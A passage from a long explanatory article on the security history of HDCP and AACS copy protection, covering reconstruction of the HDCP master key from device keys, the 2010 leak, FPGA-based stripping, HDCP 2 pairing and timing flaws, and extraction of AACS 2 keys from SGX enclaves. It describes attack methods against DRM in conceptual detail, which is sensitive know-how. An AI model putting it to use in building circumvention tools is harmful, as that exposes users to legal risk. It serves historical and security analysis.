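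To find out how often this would happen with real identifiers, Crosby and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of each size and counted those that contained forty suitable devices:

| Devices in the set | Probability that they are enough |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.295 |
| 42 | 0.773 |
| 44 | 0.940 |
| 46 | 0.982 |
| 48 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.999 |

Anyone can read a device's identifier, so an attacker can check whether a set of devices is suitable before extracting any private keys.

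Intel's specification does not explain how the licensing body makes private keys. Crosby and colleagues inferred that it used a matrix, and proved that any other method would be equivalent to using a matrix. The four identifiers above show why. Any other device, D, uses an identifier only to decide which of its own numbers to add, so its total for the fourth identifier always equals its total for the first plus its total for the second minus its total for the third. A genuine fourth device must calculate the same total as D, whichever device D is. Its private keys must therefore behave like the same combination of the other three devices' keys, however the licensing body produced them. To prevent the attack, the licensing body would have to change the calculation inside the devices.

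### Signatures and longer keys

One possible repair is for the licensing body to sign every identifier. Devices would then reject the home-made device C, whose identifier has no signature.

Crosby and colleagues argued that this would achieve very little. Someone tapping the cable would still see two genuine identifiers and could calculate their private keys. A maker of unlicensed screens could copy a real television's identifier and signature and calculate its private keys. If the licensing body then revoked that identifier, it would also cut off the television's owner.

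The researchers also described a way to evade revocation in the existing system, which they called parroting. An unlicensed screen with the master key sends the player's own identifier back to it and calculates the matching private keys, so the screen has no fixed identifier to revoke. This works only if the licensing body makes keys for players and screens in the same way, which the researchers had assumed for simplicity. It could instead make players' keys from the columns of the matrix and screens' keys from the rows. The matrix would then not have to be symmetric, and parroting would fail, but the other attacks would still work. The draft specification from Digital Content Protection LLC suggests such a split, because it requires identifiers to be unique among transmitters and, separately, among receivers.

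Another possible repair is to give each device more than forty numbers, so that an attacker needs more devices. But under the licence of the time, a manufacturer could buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000, or $1.60 each. Forty pairs cost $64 at that rate, and any manufacturer that placed such an order had far more than it needed to calculate the master key. Crosby and colleagues remarked that the authority was in essence selling a large portion of its secret to every licensee. To withstand a leak of one such order, each device would need more than 10,000 private numbers, which would take up 70 kilobytes of secret memory instead of 280 bytes, and two dishonest manufacturers working together could still defeat the scheme.

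One of Felten's readers pointed out in 2006 that a dishonest employee could calculate forty new sets of keys from the company's own and leak those instead. The new sets would reveal the master key just as well, and the licensing body could not look up who had bought them.

### Four discoveries in one year

When Intel launched HDCP in February 2000, it expected revocation to deal with leaks. Lammers (2000), in *Copy protection proposed for digital displays*, reported that the licensing body could track down a violated key and revoke it, for example over a satellite broadcast network. eWeek's *Duping Dupes* (2001) said HDCP would make unauthorised copies of high-definition video "virtually impossible". By then, Fox, Universal, Disney and Warner Bros. had endorsed HDCP.

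Scott Crosby, of Carnegie Mellon University, posted his note on 9 May 2001. He said he was unqualified to judge the cryptography, so he had looked at the exchange of identifiers instead. He also said he might be "an idiot" who had made a stupid mistake.

Keith Irwin found the same flaw without knowing of Crosby's note and put his paper, *Four Simple Cryptographic Attacks on HDCP* (Irwin, 2001), online in July. He argued that an attacker might not have to open any devices, because the 56-bit key for a single connection was short enough to find by trial and error. The attacker would need 1,600 such searches, which Irwin thought would take a few years. He concluded that the revocation list was "virtually useless", since a revoked device's keys still help an attacker to break the rest of the system. His estimate that an attacker would need 73 random devices on average seems too high, because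 the probabilities Crosby and colleagues found imply an average of about 42.

Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer who had helped design the Twofish cipher, announced a break at the Hackers at Large conference in the Netherlands that August. He said that an experienced computer specialist with four PCs and fifty HDCP displays could recover the master key in about two weeks. It takes fifty random devices to be almost certain of having enough. He told IT World Canada that others had found flaws but that his was the first "complete attack". However, Crosby's note had already explained in May how to calculate private keys for any identifier.

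Ian Goldberg, Robert Johnson, Dawn Song and David Wagner made the fourth discovery and joined Crosby to write the 2001 paper. In a personal statement published with the slides for their talk, Crosby described the attack as a "20-minute straightforward application of 40-year-old math". If four parties could find the flaw from a public specification within months of one another, Intel could not expect it to stay unknown for long.

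### The paper that Ferguson withheld

Ferguson had written up his attack but decided not to publish it because of the DMCA. An Electronic Frontier Foundation lawyer had warned him that he could be sued or prosecuted even for posting the paper on his own website, according to a SecurityFocus report that McCullagh (2001) forwarded to a mailing list in *Dutch crypto whiz broke dig-vid scheme*.

Two recent cases made the danger seem real. In July, US authorities had arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, over software he had written in Russia for decoding electronic books. The music industry had also threatened Felten and his co-authors over a paper on copy protection for music. Ferguson travelled to the United States regularly for work and to see family. He wrote in *Censorship in action* (Ferguson, 2001) that legal fees alone would bankrupt him. Intel had not threatened him, but a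 film studio or the US Department of Justice could act without Intel. He told IT World Canada that he would have liked to send Intel the paper but did not know the legal consequences.

Felten's team had gone to court for the right to publish, and Ferguson supported them with a sworn statement, *Declaration of Neils Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2001). It reproduces an email of 8 August in which he told the chair of a workshop on digital rights management that he would not submit his paper.

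Crosby and colleagues presented the same flaw at that workshop on 5 November, so Ferguson's silence kept it out of the research literature for three months at most. Crosby's and Irwin's notes were online throughout. The law may have had more effect on later research. Crosby said that Ferguson's declaration and Sklyarov's arrest had made him realise what he was risking, and that he did not expect to analyse any more such schemes while the DMCA stayed as it was.

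Ferguson also argued that the law would hurt the industry, because it discouraged researchers from reporting flaws while they were still cheap to fix. HDCP monitors were not yet on sale in August 2001. He predicted that somebody would eventually repeat his work and publish the master key after manufacturers had built HDCP into every device. The key appeared online in 2010, but the industry can't blame Ferguson's silence for the delay in fixing the flaw, because it had had Crosby's paper since 2001.

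Intel spokesperson Daven Oswalt said in HITB's *HDCP Digital Video Encryption System crypto standard cracked says Niels* (2001) that the company had received several reports of a break and that none had held up. Crosby's note, which was correct, had been public for three months by then. Oswalt added that HDCP met its goal of "preventing the casual copying and distribution" of entertainment. That claim is easier to defend, because extracting keys from forty devices is not casual copying, but only one person has to do it and publish the master key.

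### Ten thousand gates

HDCP's designers told Crosby and colleagues that the scheme had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the building blocks of a digital chip. The researchers blamed this limit for the designers' decision to invent algorithms instead of using established ones. They estimated that a secure design would fit into 30,000 gates: 18,000 for RSA, a standard public-key algorithm, 3,000 for a standard cipher and 9,000 for the rest of HDCP. They had not checked whether the standard cipher was fast enough for uncompressed video.

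In April 2006, Felten proposed an established alternative called Diffie–Hellman in Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better*. Each device has a secret number a and a public value gᵃ mod p, where g and p are the same for all devices. Device A raises B's public value to the power of its own secret, B does the same with A's, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p. Because the method uses powers rather than sums, an attacker has no practical way to solve the equations. The devices' secrets can also be independent of one another, so knowing forty of them reveals nothing about a forty-first.

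A reader objected that Diffie–Hellman alone does not show that a device has a licence, since anyone can choose a secret and calculate its public value. The licensing body would therefore have to sign each device's public value. Signatures would help much more here than in HDCP, because an attacker could not calculate the secret behind a signed value. If one device's secret leaked, people could copy that device, but the licensing body could stop them by revoking it. HDCP 2, a later redesign, adopted standard algorithms.

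Felten thought HDCP looked so much like a simplified Diffie–Hellman that its designers probably knew what they wanted but could not fit it into 10,000 gates. He admitted he had no proof that they knew of the weakness. Crosby and colleagues thank Intel and Digital Content Protection LLC for pointing them to Blom's work, so someone at those companies knew by late 2001 of a paper in which Blom states outright that k users can learn every key. Perhaps nobody there had read it when Intel designed HDCP in 1999.

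The cost of the extra gates is also uncertain. In Princeton CITP's *HDCP*, Felten estimated that 10,000 gates cost up to about $100, though perhaps much less. A reader who had worked on chips with more than a million gates replied that a whole chip cost less than half that. The extra 20,000 gates would have added up to $200 to the price of each device by Felten's estimate, but less than a dollar by the reader's.

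Felten concluded that HDCP's main purpose was legal. Uncompressed high-definition video arrived too fast for pirates to record affordably at the time, and he expected the master key to be public before recording became affordable. But the DMCA protects even weak encryption, so HDCP would let copyright owners sue the makers of unlicensed screens and converters. One reader asked why the industry had not added a "do not copy" flag to the signal instead, which would have been even cheaper. Fred von Lohmann, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, replied that the DMCA does not require manufacturers to obey such flags, so the industry needed encryption or some kind of handshake.

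Another reader, an engineer who had worked on several failed security systems, suspected a misunderstanding. He imagined a manager hearing that a design with 30,000 gates would take three million years to break, and deciding that one with 10,000 gates would last a million years, which was long enough. Felten accepted this was possible, but thought managers who cared about security would have listened when their engineers objected.

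A misunderstanding could explain the original design, but not why it was kept after the cryptanalysis. Crosby and colleagues recommended in 2001 that the industry replace HDCP with standard cryptography, when few HDCP devices were in use. In April 2003, Digital Content Protection LLC issued a draft of version 1.1 that kept the forty private numbers and the same sums. The draft also extended their use from DVI, the only connector version 1.0 covered, to the new HDMI connector, which television makers later adopted.

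## What did the publication of the HDCP master key in 2010 change?

On 13 September 2010, somebody posted an array of 1,600 numbers on Pastebin, a website for sharing text. In a note above the array, the poster called it the HDCP master key, explained how to make device keys from it and asked readers to copy it elsewhere. The news spread through a link on Twitter, according to TechSpot.

Intel confirmed on 16 September that the published numbers worked. "It does appear to be a master key," its spokesman Tom Waldrop said in Fox News' *HDTV Code Crack Is Real, Intel Confirms*. Intel had used the numbers to derive device keys, which worked with genuine device keys.

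### A leak or a reconstruction?

Someone with access to the licensing body's secrets could have copied the matrix, or someone could have calculated it from the private keys of about forty devices, as Crosby and colleagues had described in 2001. Waldrop said in Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol* that Intel was investigating how someone might have obtained or determined the key. Intel reportedly came to believe that the key had been reconstructed.

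Intel had a way to tell whether the published matrix was stolen or calculated from devices, though it does not seem to have said whether it used it. HDCP adds twenty entries of the matrix at a time and keeps only the last 56 bits of the total. Adding 2⁵⁴ to every entry in a row increases each total by 20 × 2⁵⁴, which is exactly five times 2⁵⁶, so the last 56 bits stay the same. Changes of this kind give about 10⁴⁸ different matrices that all produce working keys. Anyone who calculates the matrix from devices gets one of these and cannot tell which is the original. A stolen copy would match Intel's matrix exactly, unless the thief had altered it.

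On 28 December 2024, segher and Wanda told the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany, that they had reconstructed the HDCP master key and posted it (*The Master Key*, 2024). They said they first found seven to nine sets of device keys in update files that manufacturers had published for their products. A colleague then bought about 45 graphics cards. The cards stored their HDCP keys in encrypted form, but a flaw in the security processor on Nvidia's chips exposed the secrets needed to decrypt them. Every chip of that type had the same secrets, so one successful attack was enough to decrypt the keys on all the cards.

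The numbers in this account are plausible, since Crosby and colleagues calculated that this many random devices are nearly always enough. The account is also consistent with segher's earlier work, which included finding private keys for Sony's PlayStation 3. But nobody seems to have confirmed it independently, and by 2024 anyone could have read how such an attack works.

The speakers may still be able to prove their claim. They said they had filled the undetermined parts of the matrix with random numbers to hide which devices they had used, and their slides give the random number generator's starting value. If they published their program and the original device keys, others could check whether running the program on those keys produces exactly the matrix posted in 2010.

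An experiment at Stony Brook University shows that reconstructing the master key was practical and did not require an accomplice at Intel. Rob Johnson, one of Crosby's co-authors, Mikhail Rubnich and Andres DelaCruz extracted the private keys of 41 HDCP monitors, using a method that Irwin had described in 2001, and then calculated the master key. They used ordinary hardware and did no visible damage to the monitors. They announced their result in January 2011, four months after the Pastebin post, so it does not show where the posted key came from.

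Reconstruction is therefore the more likely explanation. It is also worse for the licensing body, which could have prevented a theft with better security at its offices but could not stop people from buying monitors and graphics cards to extract their keys.

### Why no revocation list could help

Films and broadcasts carry HDCP's revocation lists in a file called a system renewability message. Under the 2003 draft specification from Digital Content Protection LLC, the licensing body signs each file and players must verify the signature, which prevents outsiders from revoking honest customers' televisions.

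A revoked television's private keys still produce the right number, so revocation works only because the player does not send video to revoked devices. Each revocation makes one of an attacker's extracted key sets useless. With the master key, an unlicensed screen can generate a new set each time it turns on, so it never runs out of keys.

The field sizes in the draft limit one message to about 3.3 million of the 138 billion valid identifiers. Even without that limit, a list of all 138 billion would take 689 gigabytes, at five bytes each, and would also revoke every genuine television. The licensing body can't revoke unlicensed players this way either, because the lists apply only to devices that receive video.

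Replacing the matrix would have made devices already in use incompatible with new players, unless manufacturers put both old and new keys in each new player. Those players would still have had to accept the old keys whenever someone connected an old television.

Paul Kocher, chief scientist at the security company Cryptography Research, told the trade publication Cablefax that even with an improved protocol, set-top boxes would have to support the broken version for as long as people kept their existing televisions. An attacker could therefore pretend to have an old television. The licensing body could protect new films only by making them unwatchable on equipment that customers had bought because it supported HDCP.

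### A chip that anyone could buy

Intel publicly argued that the key was hard to use. Waldrop told Fox News that a pirate would have to "implement it in silicon", meaning make a chip, and then build it into a device. He thought the work and expense would deter people. He also said, in Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*, that Intel did not believe software could replace the chip.

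Schneier (2010), in *Master HDCP Key Cracked*, quoted a news report that made a similar comparison with DVDs. Software alone could decrypt a DVD, but HDCP required custom hardware, so the main threat was likely to come from black-market manufacturers. Within forty minutes, two of his readers had suggested a cheaper option, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a mass-produced chip whose circuits the buyer can configure. Nobody would have to pay a factory to make a custom chip. One reader estimated that a suitable board would cost $300 to $500. The other pointed out that once somebody had a working design, people could share it online like a program.

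Benno Lomb, a final-year student at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, and his professor, Tim Güneysu, built such a device the following year. A university press release on the news service idw presents the project as a response to Intel's claim about cost. *Decrypting HDCP-protected Video Streams Using Reconfigurable Hardware* (Lomb and Güneysu, 2011) describes how they programmed a low-cost FPGA to perform all of HDCP's cryptography and process the video. Their board sat between a player and a screen, decrypted the signal and passed it on unprotected.

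The materials cost about €200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel HDCP Cracked Using $350 Hardware Kit*, while The Register's *Cheap-as-chips kit smashes Intel's HD video encryption* (2011) puts the price at a little over $200. Güneysu said the aim was to examine HDCP's security and find out what it would really cost to defeat, not to help people copy films.

The experiment disproved Intel's claim about expense, but not its claim that the work took skill. Recording the video was also awkward for pirates because HDMI carries it uncompressed. At 24 frames a second and three bytes per pixel, a two-hour high-definition film takes up about 1.1 terabytes, more than forty times the capacity of a single-layer Blu-ray disc. Kocher told Cablefax that a pirate would probably compress the film again, but that good equipment for doing this in real time was still hard to make. He still expected somebody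 to build a capture system within a few years.

### A lawful use for the key

*Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links*, by the engineer Andrew Huang, writing as bunnie, describes a use for the master key that does not involve copying films. In December 2011 Huang presented NeTV, a device that overlays a web page on the picture from a player or set-top box. A viewer watching a political debate, for example, could run comments from Twitter across the bottom of the screen.

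NeTV reads the two identifiers as the player and television exchange them, and uses the master key to calculate the number the two devices share. It can then encrypt its own pixels exactly as the player would. Wherever the web page should appear, NeTV replaces the film's encrypted pixels with its own, and the television decrypts everything together. The television does not detect the change because HDCP does not check whether the picture has been altered. Huang explained that cheap cables introduce many small errors, so a strict check would require better cables or error correction.

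NeTV never decrypts the film. A half-transparent overlay would require decryption, because the device would have to mix its own colours with the film's, so Huang made each pixel come entirely from either NeTV or the film. He argued that without decryption there was no circumvention, so the DMCA did not apply. He also hoped that giving the master key a legitimate commercial use would make it harder to treat the key itself as a circumvention tool.

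Huang's second argument seems stronger than his first. The DMCA's definition of circumvention covers avoiding or bypassing a technical lock as well as decrypting a work, so a court might not have accepted decryption as the only test. But the ban on tools depends partly on their other uses, and the NeTV was on sale as an ordinary product. One of Huang's readers remarked that it would also give people with the right skills an affordable board for removing HDCP. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

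Revocation also works poorly against a device like NeTV, which has no identifiers of its own and uses those of the owner's player and television. The licensing body could block NeTV only by revoking the television.

### Why so little changed for customers

On the day Intel confirmed the key, Felten wrote for Princeton CITP that he expected consumers to notice little. He called HDCP less a security system than "a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market", and thought its main practical effect had been to add one more way for electronics to "fail to work properly with your TV". He expected mainstream manufacturers to keep their licences, though he thought some might take a few more liberties to make things work for their customers.

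Intel's statements partly support this view. Waldrop told Fox News that HDCP relied on licensing agreements and that Intel could use the law against improper products. TechSpot reports that Intel argued several hundred licensees would keep using the technology. None of this depended on the master key remaining secret.

Manufacturers have a further reason to keep their HDCP licences when their products also need other licences. A maker of Blu-ray players could use the leaked matrix to generate HDCP keys without a licence, but it would still need AACS keys, and the terms for those require it to use approved outputs. A maker of screens or converters has more freedom because its products do not have to decrypt discs.

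A reader of Felten's, using the name "HDMI Developer", said an HDCP licence cost $15,000, with another $15,000 for HDMI and $100,000 for compliance tests. If those figures are right, the saving from going without a licence would matter far more to a small company than to a large manufacturer, which would also have more to lose in a lawsuit.

Film pirates had little need of the master key because they could already copy the compressed film from the disc, and they had other ways around HDCP. In the Doom9 thread *HDCP Master key just cracked?* (hajj_3, 2010), one member replied to the report of the leak that it had always been possible to build a device around a licensed receiver chip, which already contained valid keys, and send the decrypted video to another output. Some of Schneier's readers said that such devices were on sale, though they disagreed about how common they were. The licensing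 body could revoke the keys in those chips, but after September 2010 a manufacturer could make devices that the licensing body could not revoke.

The leak could have mattered more for television broadcasts, which pirates could not simply copy from a disc. Techdirt's *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key Is Out* criticised the US Federal Communications Commission for recently accepting a studio proposal that took away viewers' use of analogue connections, and said the protection the public had received in exchange was now worthless. There are no reliable figures for how many recordings or unlicensed devices relied on the leaked key, so the claim that it had little effect rests mainly on how the industry behaved.

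The first warning had not changed that behaviour much either. In 2006, Felten wrote for Princeton CITP that, as far as he could tell, Crosby and colleagues' paper had not changed Hollywood's plans for HDCP. Perhaps, as he believed, the studios valued legal control more than the encryption, or perhaps they agreed with Intel that HDCP only had to stop casual copying.

### Why nobody fought over the numbers

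There is no sign that Intel tried to remove the master key from the web. Hackaday (2010) reported that it was still on Pastebin on 24 September, eleven days after it was posted, and TechRadar's *Intel* reports that other websites had published it too. Intel directed its threats at people who might build devices with the key. Waldrop told Silicon UK that Intel could take action if someone used the information "to create a circumvention device".

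Intel has not explained this choice, but it had less to gain from suppression than AACS LA had in 2007. AACS LA could hope to limit copying until its new discs came out, but Intel had no replacement on the way for existing devices, and any manufacturer would need only one surviving copy of the matrix. Intel was also a founder of AACS LA, so it presumably knew what had happened at Digg.

The public was interested in the leak. solafide, in *HDCP Master Key Revealed*, called it "a great day for content freedom", and the post drew 747 comments on Slashdot. The Day Against DRM campaign urged people to act over Intel's threats. But no large website was deleting users' posts, so people had no equivalent of Digg to rebel against. The AACS key had also attracted little attention in the two months before AACS LA sent its letters, which suggests that the lack of suppression was the main reason for the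 calm in 2010.

The length of the key probably mattered too. People had sung the AACS key and put it in headlines, but the HDCP matrix takes up 11,200 bytes, far too many for either. It was also less useful to ordinary film fans, who needed to build or buy hardware to do anything with it.

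## Did the redesigned versions keep their secrets better?

The licensing body could not replace the HDCP matrix in devices already sold, but it had published HDCP 2.0, a successor to the whole scheme, in October 2008, two years before the leak. HDCP 2.0 applied to newer kinds of connection, such as wireless video. A version for HDMI cables followed only in 2013, so in 2010 the HDMI sockets on televisions still relied on the matrix. AACS LA introduced the second version of AACS in 2015 for Ultra HD Blu-ray, the disc format for 4K films.

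### A separate key pair for every receiver

HDCP 2 uses RSA, whose public keys contain the product of two large secret primes. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. Digital Content Protection LLC's *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012), a draft of version 2.2, gives each receiver, such as a television, its own RSA key pair. The receiver also holds a certificate that contains its identifier, its public key and the licensing body's signature.

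A player and a television connect as follows:

1. The television sends its certificate. The player checks the signature and looks for the identifier on the revocation list.
2. The player picks a random 128-bit number, encrypts it with the television's public key and sends it.
3. The television decrypts the number with its private key and returns a value that proves it succeeded.
4. The player times another exchange, which the television must complete within seven milliseconds. This is meant to stop people from sending films to a distant receiver over the internet.
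5. The player uses the shared number to send a session key, with which both devices encrypt and decrypt the video.

The receivers' private keys are independent, so an attacker who extracts the keys from forty televisions learns nothing about the key in a forty-first. With the keys from forty suitable HDCP 1.x devices, an attacker can recover the whole matrix. Revocation is useful again because an attacker whose key is revoked has to extract another instead of calculating one.

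However, the basic revocation list has room for only 944 identifiers, including those of revoked HDCP 1.x devices. The licensing body can add extensions, but a device only has to be able to store the basic list. That may be enough while each key takes effort to extract, but not if somebody finds an easy way to extract keys from a popular model.

HDCP 2 depends on three kinds of permanent secret:

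| Secret | Who holds it | What a leak would allow | Can the licensing body revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver's private key | One receiver | Copies of that receiver | Yes |
| Global constant | Every licensed device | Unlicensed players | No |
| Signing key | The licensing body | Any number of unlicensed receivers | No |

The global constant is a 128-bit number that all HDCP 2 devices share and use to encrypt or decrypt video. According to Intel's *HDCP 2.3 RX Architecture*, receivers for version 2.3, from 2018, still store it. A leak of the constant would do far less harm than the leak of the matrix did, because an eavesdropper would still need the session key. The constant is the only permanent secret in a player, so anyone who knew it could build a player that works with every television. But film pirates want to receive video, which also requires a receiver's private key.

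The signing key replaced the matrix as the system's central secret. Anyone who had it could certify unlimited unlicensed receivers and sign false revocation lists that shut out honest customers' televisions. Unlike the matrix, it cannot be reconstructed from devices, which contain only signatures and the matching public key, so a thief would have to get it from the licensing body. HDCP 2 thus removed the attack that probably produced the 2010 leak, but theft from the licensing body would be just as damaging as before.

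### A flaw that needed no stolen keys

The first versions of HDCP 2 had a flaw that attackers could exploit without opening any device. The cryptographer Matthew Green described it in *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012). The flaw was in a feature called pairing, which lets a player and television skip the slow RSA step when they reconnect. Both then need the random number from step 2, but some televisions have nowhere safe to store it. The television therefore encrypts the number with an internal key and gives the result to the player to store.

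The television encrypts the number by combining it with a mask, using an operation called XOR that cancels itself out when repeated. If the number is 0110 and the mask is 1011, the result is 1101. Combining 1101 with the same mask gives 0110 again. The encryption is safe only if the television never uses a mask twice.

In version 2.1, the mask depended only on the television's internal key and a random value that the player sent. Players do not have to prove they are licensed, so an attacker could pose as a player and make the television repeat an old mask. The television would then decrypt a number that the attacker had recorded from an earlier connection. The attacker could use that number to decrypt the earlier connection's video and possibly interfere in later connections.

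Martin Kaiser confirmed the flaw on a Samsung television and a Galaxy S II phone. Green also explained how to defeat the seven-millisecond test, using a weakness that Alon Ziv of Discretix had found earlier. Slow televisions could calculate their answer before the clock started. The player and television agreed on a method in unprotected messages, so an attacker between them could make the player allow this extra time while the television ran the ordinary test.

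Green took his post down while manufacturers worked on fixes, and put it back on 27 August 2012, after the licensing body updated the specification. In version 2.2 the mask also depends on a fresh random value from the television, so an attacker can no longer force it to repeat. The answer to the timing test now differs between the two methods. Green thought these changes dealt with both problems, "at least in new devices".

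Devices already sold were harder to protect. Digital Content Protection LLC's August 2012 draft still required version 2.2 devices to work with 2.0 and 2.1 devices, so buying a new player did not fix the weakness in an old television. The 2013 HDMI version dropped this requirement without cutting off existing devices, because no earlier version of HDCP 2 had run over HDMI.

### Old screens and the LegendSky converter

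Compatibility with HDCP 1.x was a bigger problem. As long as players used the old scheme to send every film to old screens, anyone with the published matrix could decrypt those transmissions.

The licensing body lets film companies mark video as Type 0, which may go to any HDCP device, or Type 1, which may not go to HDCP 1.x devices. Later rules also keep Type 1 video from devices that use versions 2.0 and 2.1. Type 1 is common on Ultra HD discs, according to *HDCP Management*, a guide from the audiovisual equipment maker Biamp. A display that supports only HDCP 1.4 cannot show Type 1 video.

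With Type 1, the studios shut out equipment that customers already owned, which Kocher had thought impractical for existing films. This was easier with a new format because most people who wanted 4K films needed a new television anyway.

The rule works only if repeaters, the amplifiers and splitters between a player and a screen, comply with it. A repeater decrypts the video and encrypts it again for the next device. Intel's *Security Considerations* tells designers to block Type 1 video from leaving a repeater under HDCP 1.4, but no cipher enforces this. A repeater must also report whether an HDCP 1.x device is connected behind it, and a noncompliant repeater can report this falsely.

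In November 2015 the Chinese company LegendSky released the HDFury Integral, a converter that accepted video under HDCP 2.2 and could pass it on under an older version. Warner Bros. and Digital Content Protection LLC sued on 31 December. LegendSky argued that its device only converted the protection to an earlier version rather than stripping it, and that the DMCA permitted this. The parties settled in May 2016, so no court ruled on that argument.

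LegendSky had a point about converters in general, since the specification has a section on converting HDCP 2 to HDCP 1.x. The objection is to converting Type 1 video. It makes little difference to a pirate whether a device removes the encryption or converts it to HDCP 1.x, because the pirate can use the published matrix to decrypt that.

Such a converter needed valid receiver keys to get video from a player, so the licensing body should have been able to revoke it. But the licensing body first had to find out which keys the converters used, and revocation would reach customers' players only with new content. A lawsuit could stop the sale of all the converters at once.

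### Receiver keys of 1,024 bits

The security of a receiver's private key also depends on how hard it is to factor the number in its public key. That number is 1,024 bits long in both the 2012 draft and Intel's *F-Tile DisplayPort IP Design Example User Guide* (2025), which covers version 2.3. *Why Large, High-Res Displays Need HDCP 2.3*, an article by the chip-design company Synopsys, mentions 2,048-bit encryption instead. That seems to be a mistake, since Intel's description of a receiver shows the private key stored as two 512-bit primes.

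Factoring records are getting closer to that length. In September 2026 Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number, as Cook reported in *New RSA number factored*. The previous public record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020.

Cook estimates that an 862-bit RSA key has a strength of 74 bits, meaning that breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2⁷⁴ keys one by one. The standard formula gives 80 bits for a 1,024-bit key. Factoring a 1,024-bit number should therefore take 60 to 80 times as much work as factoring Lu's number, and a well-funded organisation may be able to do that much.

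A television sends its public key to any player that connects, so an attacker with enough computing power could factor that key and obtain the private key without opening the television. But each factorisation exposes only one television's key, which the licensing body can revoke. Pirates would probably find it cheaper to extract keys from hardware. By the same formula, factoring the licensing body's own 3,072-bit key would take more than 10¹⁵ times as much work as factoring a television's key.

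The short keys are a greater danger to recorded video. Someone who has recorded an encrypted wireless connection can factor the television's key years later and decrypt the recording, if they also have the global constant. Revocation would not help, because the recording already contains everything else they need.

Longer keys would require changes on both sides of the connection. The certificate and the message that carries the player's random number each have a fixed space for a 1,024-bit number. The specification also requires hardware to handle the private key, so a television with fixed circuits would need a new chip. Doubling the key length makes decryption about eight times slower, but the television would probably still finish in time, since it has a full second for that step.

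Incompatibility with existing devices would cost much more. New players would have to either keep accepting 1,024-bit keys, which would preserve the weakness, or refuse to send protected films to existing televisions. A new content type alone would not keep the films from those televisions, because the 2012 draft requires repeaters to treat unknown types as Type 1. Existing repeaters would still pass the video to televisions with short keys. There seems to be no published estimate of the total cost, but a household that wanted the newly protected films might have to replace both its television and its amplifier.

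### AACS 2 and Intel's enclave

AACS had no equivalent of the HDCP matrix to remove. Its revocation method worked in 2007, but attackers kept finding new keys in the memory of player programs. AACS 2 was meant to make those keys harder to reach.

AACS LA also stopped publishing its designs. The abstract of *Full AACSess*, a 2023 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, says that AACS LA kept the AACS 2 specification secret, made manufacturers sign strict non-disclosure agreements and demanded stronger protection in hardware and software. There is no official public account of how AACS 2 device keys are arranged or whether players still use the same kind of tree.

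Playing an Ultra HD disc on a PC required CyberLink's PowerDVD, Windows 10 and a seventh- to tenth-generation Intel processor with Software Guard Extensions (SGX). The motherboard also had to support SGX, and the screen needed HDCP 2.2, as gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) explains. The disc drive needed certification from AACS LA, according to GNU's *UHD Blu-ray Denies Your Freedom*, a campaign page against the format.

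SGX lets a program keep part of its code and data in an enclave, a region of memory that no other program can read, not even the operating system. The processor can also prove to a remote server that a genuine enclave is running by signing a statement with a private attestation key. PowerDVD's enclave received the AACS 2 keys only after an online check of this proof, so the keys did not have to be in the program that customers downloaded. If SGX worked as intended, nobody could read them from memory as Doom9 members had done with WinDVD.

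Researchers had already found several ways to get secrets out of enclaves. Intel fixed these flaws, but the fixes often required a new version of the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a computer. The PC's manufacturer had to release the new version, and the owner had to install it. The SGX.Fail paper *How Stuff Gets eXposed* (2022) found that manufacturers released BIOS updates between 37 and 329 days after major SGX flaws became public.

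CyberLink could have refused to supply keys to computers without the latest security updates, but many of its customers would have been unable to watch their discs. PowerDVD therefore accepted outdated machines. The researchers ran it on one, extracted the machine's attestation keys, and used those to obtain AACS 2 keys through the process that supplied keys to the enclave.

In 2007, WinDVD users could install a free update from Corel. With SGX, the update had to come from each PC's manufacturer, and neither AACS LA nor CyberLink could produce it.

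The attack also makes revocation less effective. AACS LA may be able to exclude the extracted AACS 2 keys from future discs. But if the server still accepts the stolen attestation keys, the attacker can pose as a genuine enclave and request replacement keys. Preventing this would require revoking the attestation keys as well, or refusing every computer with the same flaw.

It is unclear how well AACS 2 protects discs in 2026. The 2022 extraction proves that its keys did not stay inside the enclave, and speakers at the 2023 congress also described practical attacks on SGX. Neither shows how many discs the extracted keys still open or whether AACS LA has revoked them. A lack of newer published attacks would not be good evidence of security, because outsiders cannot study the official specification and anyone who sells a copying program has the same reason as SlySoft to keep its keys secret.

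### When Intel dropped SGX

Intel removed SGX from its consumer processors starting with the eleventh generation. In a support article last reviewed in April 2022, Intel confirmed that computers with these processors could not play Ultra HD discs. Intel kept SGX in server processors, where The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports another successful attack.

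Customers who replaced an old PC could find that the new one would not play discs they had bought, even with the same drive and copy of PowerDVD, although nobody had leaked their keys and AACS LA had not revoked them. They had to keep the old computer or buy a stand-alone player, which does not need SGX.

The change did not make the remaining PCs safer. Licensed playback continued on older processors, including machines like the one the researchers had taken keys from. As those computers age, their manufacturers have less reason to release BIOS updates, and CyberLink cannot require updates that do not exist without cutting off customers whose players still work.

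## How are leaked keys revoked in phones, PCs and servers?

AACS LA can act against a leaked key only through new discs, and the HDCP licensing body similarly depends on new films. Phones, PCs and servers are usually connected to the internet, so their makers can send them new keys, and a company that receives a signed message from a device can check whether the signing key has leaked. This should make revocation faster, although it doesn't always.

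### One key for 100,000 phones

A bank may want to know whether its app is running on an ordinary phone or on one whose owner has altered the operating system. It cannot rely on what the operating system reports, because an altered system can send a false report. Android therefore provides key attestation. The phone's secure hardware makes a key for the app and signs a statement about where that key is stored and which system the phone started with. The hardware signs with an attestation key, which a chain of certificates connects to a root signing key that Google holds. The bank's server checks the whole chain.

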